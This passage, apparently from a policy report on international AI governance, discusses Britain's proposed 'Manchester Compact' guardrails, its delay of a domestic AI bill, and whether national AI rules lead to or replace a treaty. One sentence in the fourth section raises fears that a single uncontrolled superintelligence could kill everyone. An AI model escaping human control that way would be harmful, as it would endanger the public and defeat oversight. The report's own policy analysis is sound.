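Eleven days later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

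- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The compact will probably be a political declaration, since the G20 works by consensus and does not make binding law. A declaration would be easier for Trump to accept, but he could still block it or insist on weaker wording.

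Britain is also asking other countries for promises that it has not yet written into its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Waiting could spare British companies from following two sets of rules. But a British law requiring London-based Google DeepMind to report incidents would make the second guardrail much more convincing to other governments.

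### Step, substitute or limit

Some people see national rules as a step towards a treaty, and the history of the ozone treaties supports this view. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, nine years before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. American manufacturers that already faced restrictions at home had more reason to want them abroad. National AI rules would also give negotiators trained inspectors, incident records and definitions already tested in court. The EU's early ratification of the Council of Europe convention fits this pattern.

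Others fear that national rules will take a treaty's place. A government that has passed an AI law can tell voters that it has dealt with the problem, and companies that have paid to comply with one set of rules will resist another. This is especially worrying to anyone who believes that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, because good laws in 30 countries would not prevent one from being built elsewhere. The yearly reports on biology lend the fear some support, since members still rely on them decades after the talks on inspections failed. But the United States rejected inspections because it disliked the draft, and there is little sign that satisfaction with the reports influenced its decision.

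The remaining view is that politics allows only national rules and CBMs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that binding conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and that progress would likely begin with non-binding agreements. Events since then mostly support this view. The United States has accepted an incident channel with China and talked about minimum guardrails, but its president rejects anything stronger.

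This view describes the present better than the other two, but it could go out of date quickly. Chatham House expects that lasting international rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes worse for governments than cooperating. After Chernobyl, diplomats produced a treaty in five months, partly because they could work from existing guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents. Governments that already require their AI companies to report incidents would have a similar head start. They could sign a notification treaty after a disaster and begin to carry it out the same week, whereas they couldn't enforce a limit on training until someone found the hidden chips.
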